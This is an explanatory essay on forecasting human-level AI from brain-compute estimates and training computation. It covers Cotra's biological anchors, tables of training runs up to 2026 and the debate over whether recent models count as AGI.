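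At that price, someone should build a human-level AI a little over a decade earlier than Moravec's threshold implies. Hardware at that price also arrived early. The two graphics cards that trained AlexNet in 2012 cost about $1,000 together and had a combined peak of 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s. A laboratory with Grace's budget of $100,000 could therefore have bought about 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s that year, which exceeds Moravec's brain rate of 10^14, at least in peak arithmetic. Price better explains why nobody built a human-level AI on Roadrunner than why nobody has built one since 2012.

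Kurzweil also explained in advance that software would take time, and because he set a deadline of 2029 for it, his explanation cannot excuse an indefinite delay. But his explanation gives hardware a smaller role. If researchers need nine years after the hardware becomes cheap, as he expected, the date of human-level AI depends on how fast they learn, which Yudkowsky argues nobody can graph.

### Ample hardware without the algorithm

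Byrnes accepts that the software is missing, but he thinks 10^14 FLOP/s would probably be more than enough for human-level AI if people already knew how to build it and had spent a few years making it efficient. He counts a system as human-level only if it can do original science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. In January 2023 he gave a 75 per cent chance that one gaming PC with Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card would be enough to run such a system at human speed, and an 85 per cent chance that a gaming PC from 2033 would be enough to run it at a fifth of human speed or faster.

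He starts with Carlsmith's count of spikes through synapses but uses only the lower part of the range, 10^13 to 10^14 a second, because he thinks the evidence for 10^15 synapses is poor. He then counts one FLOP per spike, where Carlsmith allows up to 100. His estimate is therefore at most 10^14 FLOP/s, close to the 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s that the RTX 4090 performs in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

Byrnes thinks even this is too high, perhaps by a factor of 100, because a program can do what the brain does without imitating neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, which takes far less work than simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them. In December 2025 he added the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 game console that ran at 3 megahertz. A programmer struggled to imitate the console perfectly on a PC a thousand times as fast, though people in the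 1990s had played its games well enough on 25-megahertz PCs. These examples make it plausible that a program could need far less computation than a simulation of neurons, but they don't show how much less, and Byrnes says he gives the factor of 100 without justification.

Other estimates are much higher. David Dalrymple, another AI researcher, estimates about 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second, because he thinks the chemistry by which synapses learn is complicated and fast. With 10^14 synapses, this makes 10^17 FLOP/s, a thousand times Byrnes's figure. If Byrnes's hundredfold reduction applied to this total, the result would be 10^15 FLOP/s, or about 12 of his graphics cards. The median forecast on the site Metaculus was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s when Byrnes wrote, for a test he considers much easier than his own. He suspects that many of the forecasters assumed no further improvement in algorithms.

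Memory is a more serious objection. A computer engineer who commented on the post counted one byte for each of 68 trillion connections and concluded that a brain-sized network would need nearly a thousand data-centre GPUs, mostly for their memory. Jacob Cannell also thinks that memory would raise the number of GPUs needed to train such a system from one to about a thousand. According to another comment, GPUs would have to treat the brain's sparse wiring as a dense table, which would take about 10^17 FLOP/s.

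Byrnes replies that the brain stores far less information than its synapses could hold. He guesses that a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of knowledge found in a language model, that this knowledge would compress to about 10^10 bits, and that the whole cortex therefore holds about 10 gigabytes. That is a thousandth of a bit per synapse, which he explains by saying that synapses also do calculations, so one fact may need a thousand of them. The RTX 4090 can read 10 gigabytes from its memory a hundred times a second. He later allowed for 100 gigabytes, which would exceed the card's 24 gigabytes of memory and which it could read only ten times a second. He does not think this matters much, because a person uses only a small part of what they know at any moment.

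The objections show that one graphics card may well be too little, but they do not refute his explanation of the delay. Even the thousand GPUs of the memory objection would have cost only about $25 million when he wrote, and several AI companies already had far more. He thinks human-level AI is missing because nobody has found the algorithm, and that faster hardware will not produce it until somebody does. This explanation is consistent with any length of delay, so the lack of human-level AI since 2008 cannot be used to test his estimate. Testing it would require a working human-level system that researchers had spent some years making efficient.

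### How much the delay should change a forecast

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much one can learn from the delay itself. It compares three hypotheses, each with a prior probability of one third. Under the first, the fastest supercomputers are enough, and human-level AI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year from 2008. Under the second, the same yearly chance begins only in 2022, when the RTX 4090 brought consumer cards close to 10^14 FLOP/s in ordinary arithmetic. Under the third, hardware has no effect on the date, and the chance is 2 per cent every year from 2008. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the probability of what happened under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent.

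| Hypothesis | Probability of no AI by 2026 | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest machines are enough, 10% a year from 2008 | 0.9^18 = 0.15 | 10% |
| Cheap machines are needed, 10% a year from 2022 | 0.9^4 = 0.66 | 44% |
| Hardware does not set the date, 2% a year from 2008 | 0.98^18 = 0.70 | 46% |

The delay cuts the probability of the supercomputer hypothesis, a mild version of the sufficiency claim, from 33 to 10 per cent. A strict version, with AI expected within a year or two of Roadrunner, would have almost no probability left. But the delay barely separates the cheap-hardware hypothesis from the one in which hardware does not matter, because four years is too short to tell a 10 per cent yearly chance of success from a 2 per cent one. The table omits the necessity claim because that claim gives no yearly chance of success.

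The result depends heavily on when hardware became cheap. Starting from 2018, when the RTX 2080 Ti reached 10^14 FLOP/s with its special circuits for 16-bit numbers, lowers the probability of the cheap-hardware hypothesis to 34 per cent. Starting from 2012, by which time Grace's $1 million would have bought enough graphics cards, lowers it to 21 per cent. A defender can raise the probabilities by assuming slower research. With a yearly chance of 5 per cent instead of 10, the supercomputer hypothesis keeps 21 per cent.

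Ten more years without human-level AI would lower the probability of the cheap-hardware hypothesis in the original table to 27 per cent and raise that of the no-effect hypothesis to 67 per cent. The arrival of human-level AI would change the probabilities much faster, and as of 2026 people disagree about whether it has arrived. Someone who thinks it arrived this year should give the cheap-hardware hypothesis 70 per cent and each of the others about 15 per cent. Even then, the arrival would be weak evidence that cheap brain-rate chips caused it, because training runs grew much larger in the same years, and a hypothesis that the opportunity began with those larger runs would fit an arrival in 2026 just as well.

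## How does counting training computation change the estimate?

The brain's operation rate measures only the computation needed to run a trained mind. Training one also requires computation for every second it spends learning. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in 2017, learned by playing about 5 million games against itself. GPT-3 processed 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) during training, so training it took at least 300 billion times as much computation as processing one token.

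Training takes so many repetitions because each one changes the network only slightly. A neural network starts with random parameters. For each example, it produces an output, and the training procedure measures the error and adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have reduced it. The adjustments have to be tiny, because a change big enough to get one example exactly right would spoil what the network had learned from the others. A larger network needs more computation per example, and because it has more parameters to set, it usually needs more examples too. Training computation therefore grows faster than running computation, and the ratio between them isn't fixed. Training Rudin's walking robot took about 10^9 times as much computation as running it for a second. For GPT-3, the ratio was at least 10^11, assuming it processes text at a person's reading speed.

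Counting training also partly answers the objection that hardware is useless without a program. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith points out that training turns computation and data into software that nobody would know how to write directly. Counting the computation used in training therefore includes part of the work of finding the program, but not the work of inventing the training method or collecting the data.

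### One lifetime at the brain's own rate

The simplest way to put a number on the brain's training is to count what it does while a person grows up. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, allows a billion seconds, about 32 years, for an infant to reach peak productivity, and uses Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

A computer that runs at exactly the brain's rate needs exactly a lifetime to do this much. For Roadrunner the sum is:

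10^24 FLOP ÷ 1.03 × 10^15 FLOP/s ≈ 9.7 × 10^8 seconds, or about 31 years

If Los Alamos had given Roadrunner to AI researchers in June 2008, with a program that learned as well as a child does, the program would have needed until 2039 to gain an adult's experience. When Los Alamos shut the machine down, the program would have had the experience of a child not yet at school. The absence of human-level AI in the years after 2008 therefore needs no special explanation. Even if the brain estimate was right, the program was available and funding was unlimited, the machine was too slow to complete the training in that time.

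This account depends on the estimate of the brain's operation rate. At 10^13 FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's range, a lifetime comes to 10^22 FLOP, which Roadrunner could have done in under four months. Even if a lifetime takes 10^24 FLOP, the account explains the absence of human-level AI only until about the middle of the 2010s. The K computer of 2011 would have needed three years for that much computation, but Summit, in 2018, would have needed about three months. To explain the absence after that, one has to add either that nobody had a program that learned as efficiently as a child or, which is nearly the same explanation, that existing programs needed far more than a lifetime's computation.

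The factory computer Moravec imagined for training robots would have done as much computation in less than twelve days as a human brain does in a lifetime, by his figure for the brain. Leaving total training computation out of the estimate therefore mattered mainly because machines need much more experience than people to learn.

### What Cotra set out to estimate

Cotra wrote the report for Open Philanthropy and circulated it as a draft. TAI in its title stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. More precisely, she requires it to make the economy grow ten times as fast, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. For the calculation, she imagines a single trained model that people copy and put to work everywhere. This is a slightly lower bar than human-level AI. Cotra told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting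 Transformative AI*, that such a model could have gaps and be somewhat less capable overall than a person.

Cotra's main question is how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms and network designs of 2020, if researchers had two to five years to work out the details. Fixing the year matters because, as Yudkowsky argued, the hardware requirement depends on what engineers know. Cotra first estimates the requirement for 2020 knowledge, then lowers it as algorithms improve.

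She also told Filan that she thought the older forecasts gave dates that were too early because forecasters underestimated how hard it would be to find the right program, even with a computer that could run it. People who thought about the question had split into two camps. One expected AI any day because hardware that matched the brain's operation rate was now cheap, and the other put it perhaps 70 years away because they thought existing methods would never get there. If finding the program takes a large but finite amount of computation, much of the probability belongs between these dates.

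Cotra worked out six biological quantities that could indicate the minimum computation needed for training, and weighted each by her probability that it is the best guide.

| Hypothesis | What it counts | Weight | Median, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | the brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 5% | 10^28 |
| Neural network, short horizon | training a brain-sized network with feedback within minutes | 20% | 10^31 |
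| Genome anchor | the same, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes and feedback after years | 10% | 3 × 10^33 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | a brain-sized network with feedback after hours or days | 30% | 3 × 10^34 |
| Neural network, long horizon | a brain-sized network with feedback after months or years | 15% | 10^38 |
| Evolution anchor | the computation in all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10% | 10^41 |
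| None of these | more than the evolution anchor | 10% | – |

Some of these figures differ in a widely read summary by Epoch AI, which swaps the weights of the short and long horizons.

The neural network anchors together have 65 per cent of the weight, so they mostly determine the forecast. They are also the least biological, because only the size of the network comes from the brain and everything else comes from how networks learned in 2020.

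### From the brain's rate to a training run

For these anchors, Cotra multiplies three numbers:

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per sample × number of samples

A subjective second is the amount of experience a person takes in during one second, which for a reader is three or four words. The unit separates the size of a model from the speed of the computer it runs on. A model that reads 3,000 words a second covers about a thousand subjective seconds in each real second, but it does no more computation per word than the same model running slowly.

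To estimate the size of a transformative model, Cotra starts from 10^15 FLOP per subjective second for the brain and makes two adjustments. A transformative model does not have to do everything a brain does, which might lower the figure by a factor of ten. But human designs tend to be worse than evolution's, which raises it by perhaps a factor of a hundred. An eye, for example, is smaller than a camera, takes less energy to make and resolves more detail. Solar panels convert sunlight more efficiently than leaves do, but they cost far more to make. Together the two adjustments multiply the brain figure by ten, to 10^16 FLOP per subjective second.

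*Parameters.* A typical network performs between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time it processes an input. Cotra expects a model working at human speed to process between 0.1 and 10 inputs per second, judging by how often synapses fire, how fast people speak and read, and how quickly they react. That makes 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She chose about 30, towards the upper end, because researchers would try to keep the number of parameters down:

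10^16 ÷ 30 ≈ 3 × 10^14 parameters

This is about the number of synapses in the brain, and some 1,700 times as many parameters as GPT-3 has.

*Samples.* From theory and from experiments with existing networks, Cotra estimated that the number of samples grows a little more slowly than the number of parameters:

1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10^14 samples

That is about two samples for every parameter. If each sample lasted one subjective second, the whole run would come to:

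10^16 × 1 × 6.5 × 10^14 = 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP

This is almost seven million times the plain lifetime figure. A factor of ten comes from the larger model. The remaining factor of 650,000 comes from experience, because the network goes through 20 million years of it, compared with 32 years for a person. On Cotra's numbers, then, human-level AI was missing in 2020 mainly because networks learn so slowly from experience, and making up for that with raw computation takes a very large amount of it.

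The formula also magnifies any error in the brain estimate. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, the model needs ten times as many parameters and 10^0.8, or about six, times as many samples. Training therefore takes about 60 times as much compute. Carlsmith's range for the brain covers four orders of magnitude, which becomes about seven in a neural network anchor. A forecast based on training compute therefore still depends on the old dispute about what a neuron computes.

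### How long before feedback arrives

Cotra calls the remaining number in the formula, subjective seconds per sample, the effective horizon length. It measures how much experience a model must process before it is clear whether a change made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback after every word, so its horizon is about a second. If a model writes novels and a person judges only the finished book, one sample might last several subjective years. Training on a million novels this way would take far more computation than training on a million next-word predictions.

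Cotra thought horizons from one second to several years were plausible and divided that range into three equal parts on a logarithmic scale. The fourth column below shows the middle horizon in each part multiplied by the size and sample numbers worked out above.

| Horizon | Range | Middle value | Simple product, in FLOP | Cotra's median, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 2 × 10^32 | 10^31 |
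| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 9 hours | 2 × 10^35 | 3 × 10^34 |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 2 × 10^38 | 10^38 |

Cotra's medians are lower than the simple products, by a factor of twenty for the short horizon and two for the long one. She combined whole probability distributions instead of middle values, and she rounded heavily, so the figures should not match exactly. She warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that the numbers were "very much in flux". An order of magnitude either way should not carry much weight in an argument about this report.

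Colossus 2, at about 10^21 FLOP/s, would take roughly a million years to perform the medium-horizon computation. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, estimated in *Forecasting transformative AI* that such a run would have cost about a million trillion dollars in 2021, much more than the world's total wealth. His estimate assumes a model ten times the size of a human brain, trained on tasks that take days, weeks or months.

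Cotra argues for a long horizon because she thinks a model could transform the economy only if it learned unfamiliar skills on the job about as quickly as people do. The standard training procedure is far less efficient than that, and after decades of use it showed no sign of becoming so. She therefore expects researchers to use it to find a model that has its own, faster way of learning, which is known as meta-learning. But testing whether a change has made a model a better learner may require watching it learn something difficult from beginning to end. Similarly, when evolution selected animals for their ability to learn, each generation took months or years, and Cotra uses that length of time as a starting guess for the horizon.

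She applied the idea to a smaller skill, learning an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person can. She assumed a horizon of one hour and a model between a bee's brain and a mouse's brain in size, with 10^11 FLOP per subjective second and 3 × 10^9 parameters. The formula gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which costs $200 million at 10^17 FLOP per dollar. Nobody had spent that much on learning video games, so the formula would not have predicted success. The failure of meta-learning up to 2020 is therefore compatible with her formula, but it does not test the formula, because a fundamental flaw in the method would have led to the same failure.

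There are also good reasons to expect shorter horizons. People can rate an action by its likely results without waiting to see them, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing its teeth. A model can imitate experts' habits without discovering for itself why they work. Many long tasks can also be divided into short ones. As Karnofsky points out, a model that has practised adding one good sentence to an unfinished essay can write a whole essay by repeating that step, so it does not need to train on a million attempts at complete essays. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 trained with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty. It was so good at fast combat that its mediocre strategy did not matter much.

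Most real work calls for both kinds of skill, so the average depends mainly on the small share of samples that last longest. If 99 per cent of samples last a second and 1 per cent last a year, the average is about 3 × 10^5 seconds, or nearly four days, almost all of it from the year-long samples. Cotra also considered a pattern in which a fixed share of the samples has the shortest horizon, the same share of the remainder has a horizon ten times as long, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80 per cent and 4.4 years, about 150,000 times as long, if it is 20 per cent, and nobody in 2020 could say which was closer to the truth.

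Cotra calls horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty, and Karnofsky reports that technical reviewers found it the most contentious part of the analysis. He believes her treatment of it overestimates the compute needed for training. She preferred the medium horizon as a compromise. If the natural horizon for meta-learning is several months, and techniques like those above shorten it by a factor of a hundred to a thousand, it becomes hours or days. She considered the long horizon a cautious default and gave an 80 per cent chance that the compute it implies, or less, would be enough.

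### The genome and evolution

For the genome anchor, Cotra keeps runtime computation comparable to the brain's and a horizon of years, but gives the model only 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, one for each byte of information in the human genome. She doubts this anchor because, by the same reasoning, a model that learns video games quickly should have cost less than $3 million to train, and nobody had managed to train one.

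For the evolution anchor, she assumes that 10^21 animals were alive at any moment during the 10^16 seconds since the first neurons. She allows each animal 10^4 FLOP/s, about the same as her figure for a tiny worm. Multiplying the three numbers gives 10^41 FLOP.

### How a lifetime grew from 10^24 to 10^28

The lifetime anchor has the smallest median in Cotra's table, but that median is still ten thousand times the computation a brain performs in 32 years.

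The larger step multiplies 10^24 by a thousand. Cotra gives four reasons for it:

- Existing models needed far more experience than a person has. GPT-3 read as much as a person could in 100 lifetimes. OpenAI's Dota program played for 200 lifetimes, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, for 10,000. None of them was close to transforming the economy.
- A larger model needs more data as well as more computation for each piece of data. The tenfold allowance for size that she made in the neural network anchors would therefore raise the cost of training by a factor of about 100.
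- Human artefacts compare especially badly with nature in what they cost to make. Paul Christiano had looked at a number of technologies for her and found that they typically used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run as their natural counterparts, but cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture. Cotra thinks that a lifetime of learning is more like manufacturing a brain than like running one.
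- Babies may start with a head start from evolution, such as a feeling for faces, for language and for how objects move. A model would have to acquire this by extra training, or researchers would have to find out by trial and error how to build it in. She puts no number on this.

These can't be multiplied together, because they overlap. The hundred lifetimes that GPT-3 spent reading already include any reading needed to make up for a baby's head start. Cotra says she chose the factor of 1,000 "somewhat arbitrarily", and she does not derive it from them. It brings the median to 10^27 FLOP, so half of the probability is for at most a thousand lifetimes' worth of computation. She drew a very wide distribution around this median, with a longer tail on the high side.

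Multiplying the brain's FLOP/s by the length of a lifetime gives only 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised this to 10^27, partly because human artefacts are inefficient. Epoch AI's summary omits this adjustment. It presents 10^27 as the result of plugging in the brain's FLOP/s, then lists the same inefficiency as a reason to think 10^27 is too low.

The last factor of ten, from 10^27 to 10^28, comes from a correction that she applied to every hypothesis.

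### Ruling out what companies could already afford

AlphaStar took about 10^23 FLOP to train in 2019, at a cost of about $1 million. Several companies could have spent far more, and presumably would have if they had seen a way to train a model that transformed the economy. Cotra took the fact that none had as evidence that small amounts of computation are not enough to train such a model, though AlphaStar learned only to play StarCraft.

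The evidence gets weaker as the price goes up. At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, a plain lifetime of 10^24 FLOP costs $10 million, which a large company could easily have risked on a promising idea. A run of 10^27 FLOP costs $10 billion, and the fact that nobody had yet made that bet says little about how it would have turned out. Cotra therefore removed all the probability below 10^23 FLOP, left everything above 10^27 alone, and cut the probability between them by a share that shrinks evenly with each order of magnitude:

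| Training computation, in FLOP | Share of the original probability that remains |
|---|---|
| 10^23 and below | none |
| 10^24 | a quarter |
| 10^25 | half |
| 10^26 | three quarters |
| 10^27 and above | all |

She then rescaled each distribution so that its probabilities again added up to 100 per cent. This is a rough version of Bayes' rule.

The lifetime anchor lost about 30 per cent of its probability in this way, all of it from below its original median of 10^27. Half of the remaining 70 per cent lies above the old 65th percentile, so that point, near 10^28, became the new median. The short-horizon anchor lost about 10 per cent, and the others less than 5.

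The correction also lowered the lifetime anchor's weight, because Cotra took the lost probability into account when she set the weights. She gave the anchor only 5 per cent partly for this reason and partly because she could not see how it would come true. Either a model at least a thousand times smaller than she expected would have to be enough, with feedback after a few seconds, or researchers would have to find, within a few years, a way of learning vastly more efficient than any they had.

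Roadrunner would need about 300,000 years for 10^28 FLOP, instead of 31 for the plain lifetime. Colossus 2 would need about four months.

### The 10 per cent set aside

Cotra gave a 10 per cent chance that the methods of 2020 would need more computation than the evolution anchor, or would not work with any amount. For instance, the training procedure might always get stuck on mediocre solutions. She thought 25 per cent would also be defensible but could not see a case for 50 per cent.

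She argues for keeping it low because networks had already beaten evolution by an enormous margin on narrower skills. AlphaStar's entire training used less computation than evolution did in one second. If training were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which were something like tiny jellyfish. Engineers can also save computation in obvious ways. Evolution's populations were far larger than necessary, and luck often decided which animals survived, while engineers can set tests that are less affected by luck.

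The 10 per cent has no median because Cotra had no way to estimate how much computation would be needed in that case. To turn the requirements into dates, she projected how fast algorithms would improve, how fast computation would get cheaper and how much companies would spend on a single training run. She skipped this step for the 10 per cent and assumed that transformative AI would not arrive before 2100. Her forecast for this century therefore could not exceed 90 per cent, however fast hardware improved.

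Epoch AI summarises the result as a probability of about 8 per cent by 2030, 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100. Of the remaining 22 per cent, 10 points are the reserve, and the other 12 come from cases in which one of the anchors is right but nobody can afford the training run by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050. She told Filan that her estimates of the required computation spanned about 22 orders of magnitude, and that people should have been very uncertain about the date before her report and should still be very uncertain after it.

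## What has come of training runs larger than a human lifetime's computation?

Companies began spending more than a human lifetime's computation, 10^24 FLOP by the plain estimate, on single AI models around 2022. PaLM, a language model that Google announced in April 2022, took about two and a half times as much to train. Google published the model's size and the amount of text it read, so anyone can check the sum. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for every token, two to produce an output and four to work out how each parameter should change:

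6 × 540 billion parameters × 780 billion tokens ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP

Few leading developers still publish how much compute they use for training. For later models, Epoch AI estimates it from the number of chips and the length of the run, or from what executives have said about the cost.

| Model | Developer and year | Training computation, in FLOP | Lifetimes of 10^24 FLOP | Quality of the estimate |
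|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI, 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 0.3 | good, from published size and data |
| PaLM | Google, 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.5 | good, from published size and data |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21 | low precision |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38 | good, from published size and data |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI, 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 64 | low precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic, 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 150 | speculative |
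| Grok 3 | xAI, 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 460 | fairly good |
| Grok 4 | xAI, 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 500 | approximate |

When Epoch has no other information about a model's training computation, it estimates it from the model's test scores. For models whose training computation Epoch knows, these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is accurate enough to work out how many human lifetimes of computation a training run used. But the estimates are not evidence that more computation produces more ability, because the method assumes that it does.

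Grok 4 cost about $490 million to train, according to Epoch AI, or roughly a dollar per 10^18 FLOP. At that price, a human lifetime's computation, without any adjustment, would cost about $1 million, a tenth of the cost at the price Cotra used in 2020.

In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. The leading models of 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, seem to have no published estimates of training compute, though their developers had the hardware for larger runs. The biggest AI data centre known to Epoch that month, Amazon and Anthropic's site at New Carlisle, had the computing power of about 700,000 H100 chips. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed for three months, that many chips would perform about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, or 2,000 human lifetimes' computation. Informal guesses for Anthropic's largest model are a little over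 half of that. Cotra's adjusted median for the lifetime anchor, 10^28 FLOP, is several times what the New Carlisle site could perform in those three months.

Newer models don't always take more computation to train. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains the best-known exception. Until late 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much computation for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, as for post-training, in which it practises particular kinds of task. Researchers then found ways to train models to reason at length before answering. Epoch roughly estimates that these methods let a model reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. OpenAI could therefore beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller model, and competition left it no time to apply the same methods to a larger one.

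Epoch's totals cover only the final training run, not the experiments that led up to it. OpenAI's projected spending on computation for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, while training GPT-4.5 cost roughly $200 million. Comparing a final run with a childhood is still reasonable, because a child doesn't have to repeat the trial and error that produced the human brain, but it understates the computation that went into developing the models.

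### Are the newest systems human-level?

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or roughly human-level AI. When a reporter asked whether he was announcing that OpenAI had achieved AGI, he answered that the term no longer had a role in the company's contract with Microsoft and was now more of a spiritual idea, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) includes responses from Australian specialists who did not accept the claim.

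The most impressive result so far came in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on it with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Within about a day, two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof as correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

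The work was a collaboration, though. Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. One technique in that proof does not carry over to whole numbers, so he replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits that he is not yet expert in them.

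Elon Musk responded to an AI's mathematical feat by saying that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026).

People who use the newest models every day report that the models do difficult work but miss faults in it, a stranger pattern than either man describes. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, by which he means matching most human experts on most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer. From a single request, it worked out how to control a small keyboard that has no public instructions and wrote six games for it. It also planned and wrote an economics paper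 whose design he thought better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But the paper ran to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. When he asked for a website that would make a famously hard literature course fun, it produced an accurate but joyless one, then a children's game with bells to ring. The model fixed each fault within minutes once he pointed it out, but never noticed one itself.

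In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly complains that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems and then misjudges what the user wanted. Noam Brown of OpenAI says the same model surpasses the best humans in some domains, and both may well be right. Long independent work is another weak point. Huxiu describes an AI that managed a small shop in San Francisco, where it fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave without question and lost $62,000 in four months.

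People arguing over whether AGI has been reached mean different things by the word. OpenAI defines it by economic value, Google DeepMind by a profile of mental abilities, and the researcher François Chollet by how efficiently a system learns, so a system could meet one definition and fail another indefinitely. Huxiu's inference that nobody has reached AGI, because a system that clearly had would end the argument, therefore doesn't follow. If AGI means doing nearly all the intellectual work people do, the main arguments that the newest systems fall short concern their judgement and their ability to run things unsupervised. Few people still dispute that one model can do a very wide range of expert work.

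### Evidence or coincidence?

When Roadrunner passed 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008, AI research hardly changed. Models that could write essays, pass professional exams and program computers appeared within a few years of the first training runs above 10^24 FLOP. This contrast suggests, but does not prove, that training compute was the right quantity to measure.

The dates alone are weak support for the lifetime figure. Carlsmith's range for the brain's operation rate puts a lifetime's computation between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP. The largest training runs passed the bottom of that range around 2017 and the top in February 2025, when xAI released Grok 3, the first model that Epoch AI places above 10^26. A breakthrough in any of those eight years would have looked like a success for the lifetime figure. If it had been equally likely to come in any year from 2000 to 2040, it had a one-in-five chance of falling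 in that window by luck. The same reasoning would also support the runtime estimates, because supercomputers passed through Carlsmith's range between 2002 and 2018, and AlexNet's breakthrough came in 2012.

The two cases differ in what people used the computers for. AlexNet did not depend on Roadrunner, whereas Google performed 2.5 × 10^24 operations to train PaLM. A record training run also requires a training method, a great deal of data and someone willing to pay, so it is far more likely than a supercomputing record to come with an advance in AI.

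Controlled comparisons give better evidence that the computation itself mattered. OpenAI trained eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on the same number of tokens. After seeing some examples, the largest got essentially every two-digit addition right. The next largest, with 13 billion parameters and about a thirteenth of the training computation, got only about half right. Since the versions shared a design and a source of text, the larger size and the extra computation used to train it must explain most of the difference.

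A lifetime's computation, about 10^24 operations, is not a special threshold. GPT-3 could write passable prose after training with a third of that amount, and PaLM, trained with two and a half times as much, solved 58 per cent of a set of school maths problems on which children of nine to twelve average about 60. Training with more than 10^24 operations does not guarantee a broad range of abilities either. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo models, which produce video, each took more than ten lifetimes' computation to train.

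PaLM provides a test of whether a lifetime of computation is enough for human-level AI, which was impossible in 2008 because no training run had been that large. Google used more than two lifetimes' worth to train PaLM, and the result was plainly not human-level. So either the brain performs well over 10^15 FLOP/s, or the training methods of 2022 achieved less per operation than a child's learning does. A faster brain can explain only part of the gap for later models, because Grok 4's training used five lifetimes of computation even if the brain performs 10^17 FLOP/s.

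### Cannell's ranking of brains and machines

Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and AI hardware, thinks the match is no coincidence. In 2022 he proposed that the ability of any well-designed learning system, biological or artificial, depends mainly on the total computation it has used to learn. He calculates this total by multiplying the operations the system performs in each step by the number of steps in its training or its growth to maturity.

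| System | Computation spent learning, in operations |
|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10^11 |
| Honeybee | 10^17 |
| AlexNet, image classifier | 5 × 10^17 |
| Lizard | 10^19 |
| AlphaGo, Go program | 5 × 10^20 |
| Cat | 2 × 10^21 |
| Raven | 2 × 10^22 |
| VPT, program that plays Minecraft | 5 × 10^22 |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 |
| Language areas of the human brain | 10^24 |
| Whole human brain | 10^25 |

His figure for a person is ten times the plain lifetime figure because he thinks an artificial network would need about 10^16 FLOP/s to equal the brain. He expects computation to be the main constraint on both brains and artificial networks, because brains that waste energy are at a disadvantage in evolution, as are companies that waste chips in the market. He also argues that the human brain has no special design and is a primate brain made larger and trained for longer, since it has the same main parts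 as other mammals' brains and human ancestors had too little time to evolve new ones. In 2022 he expected machines to match people between 2026 and 2032, and gave a 75 per cent chance of AGI by 2032.

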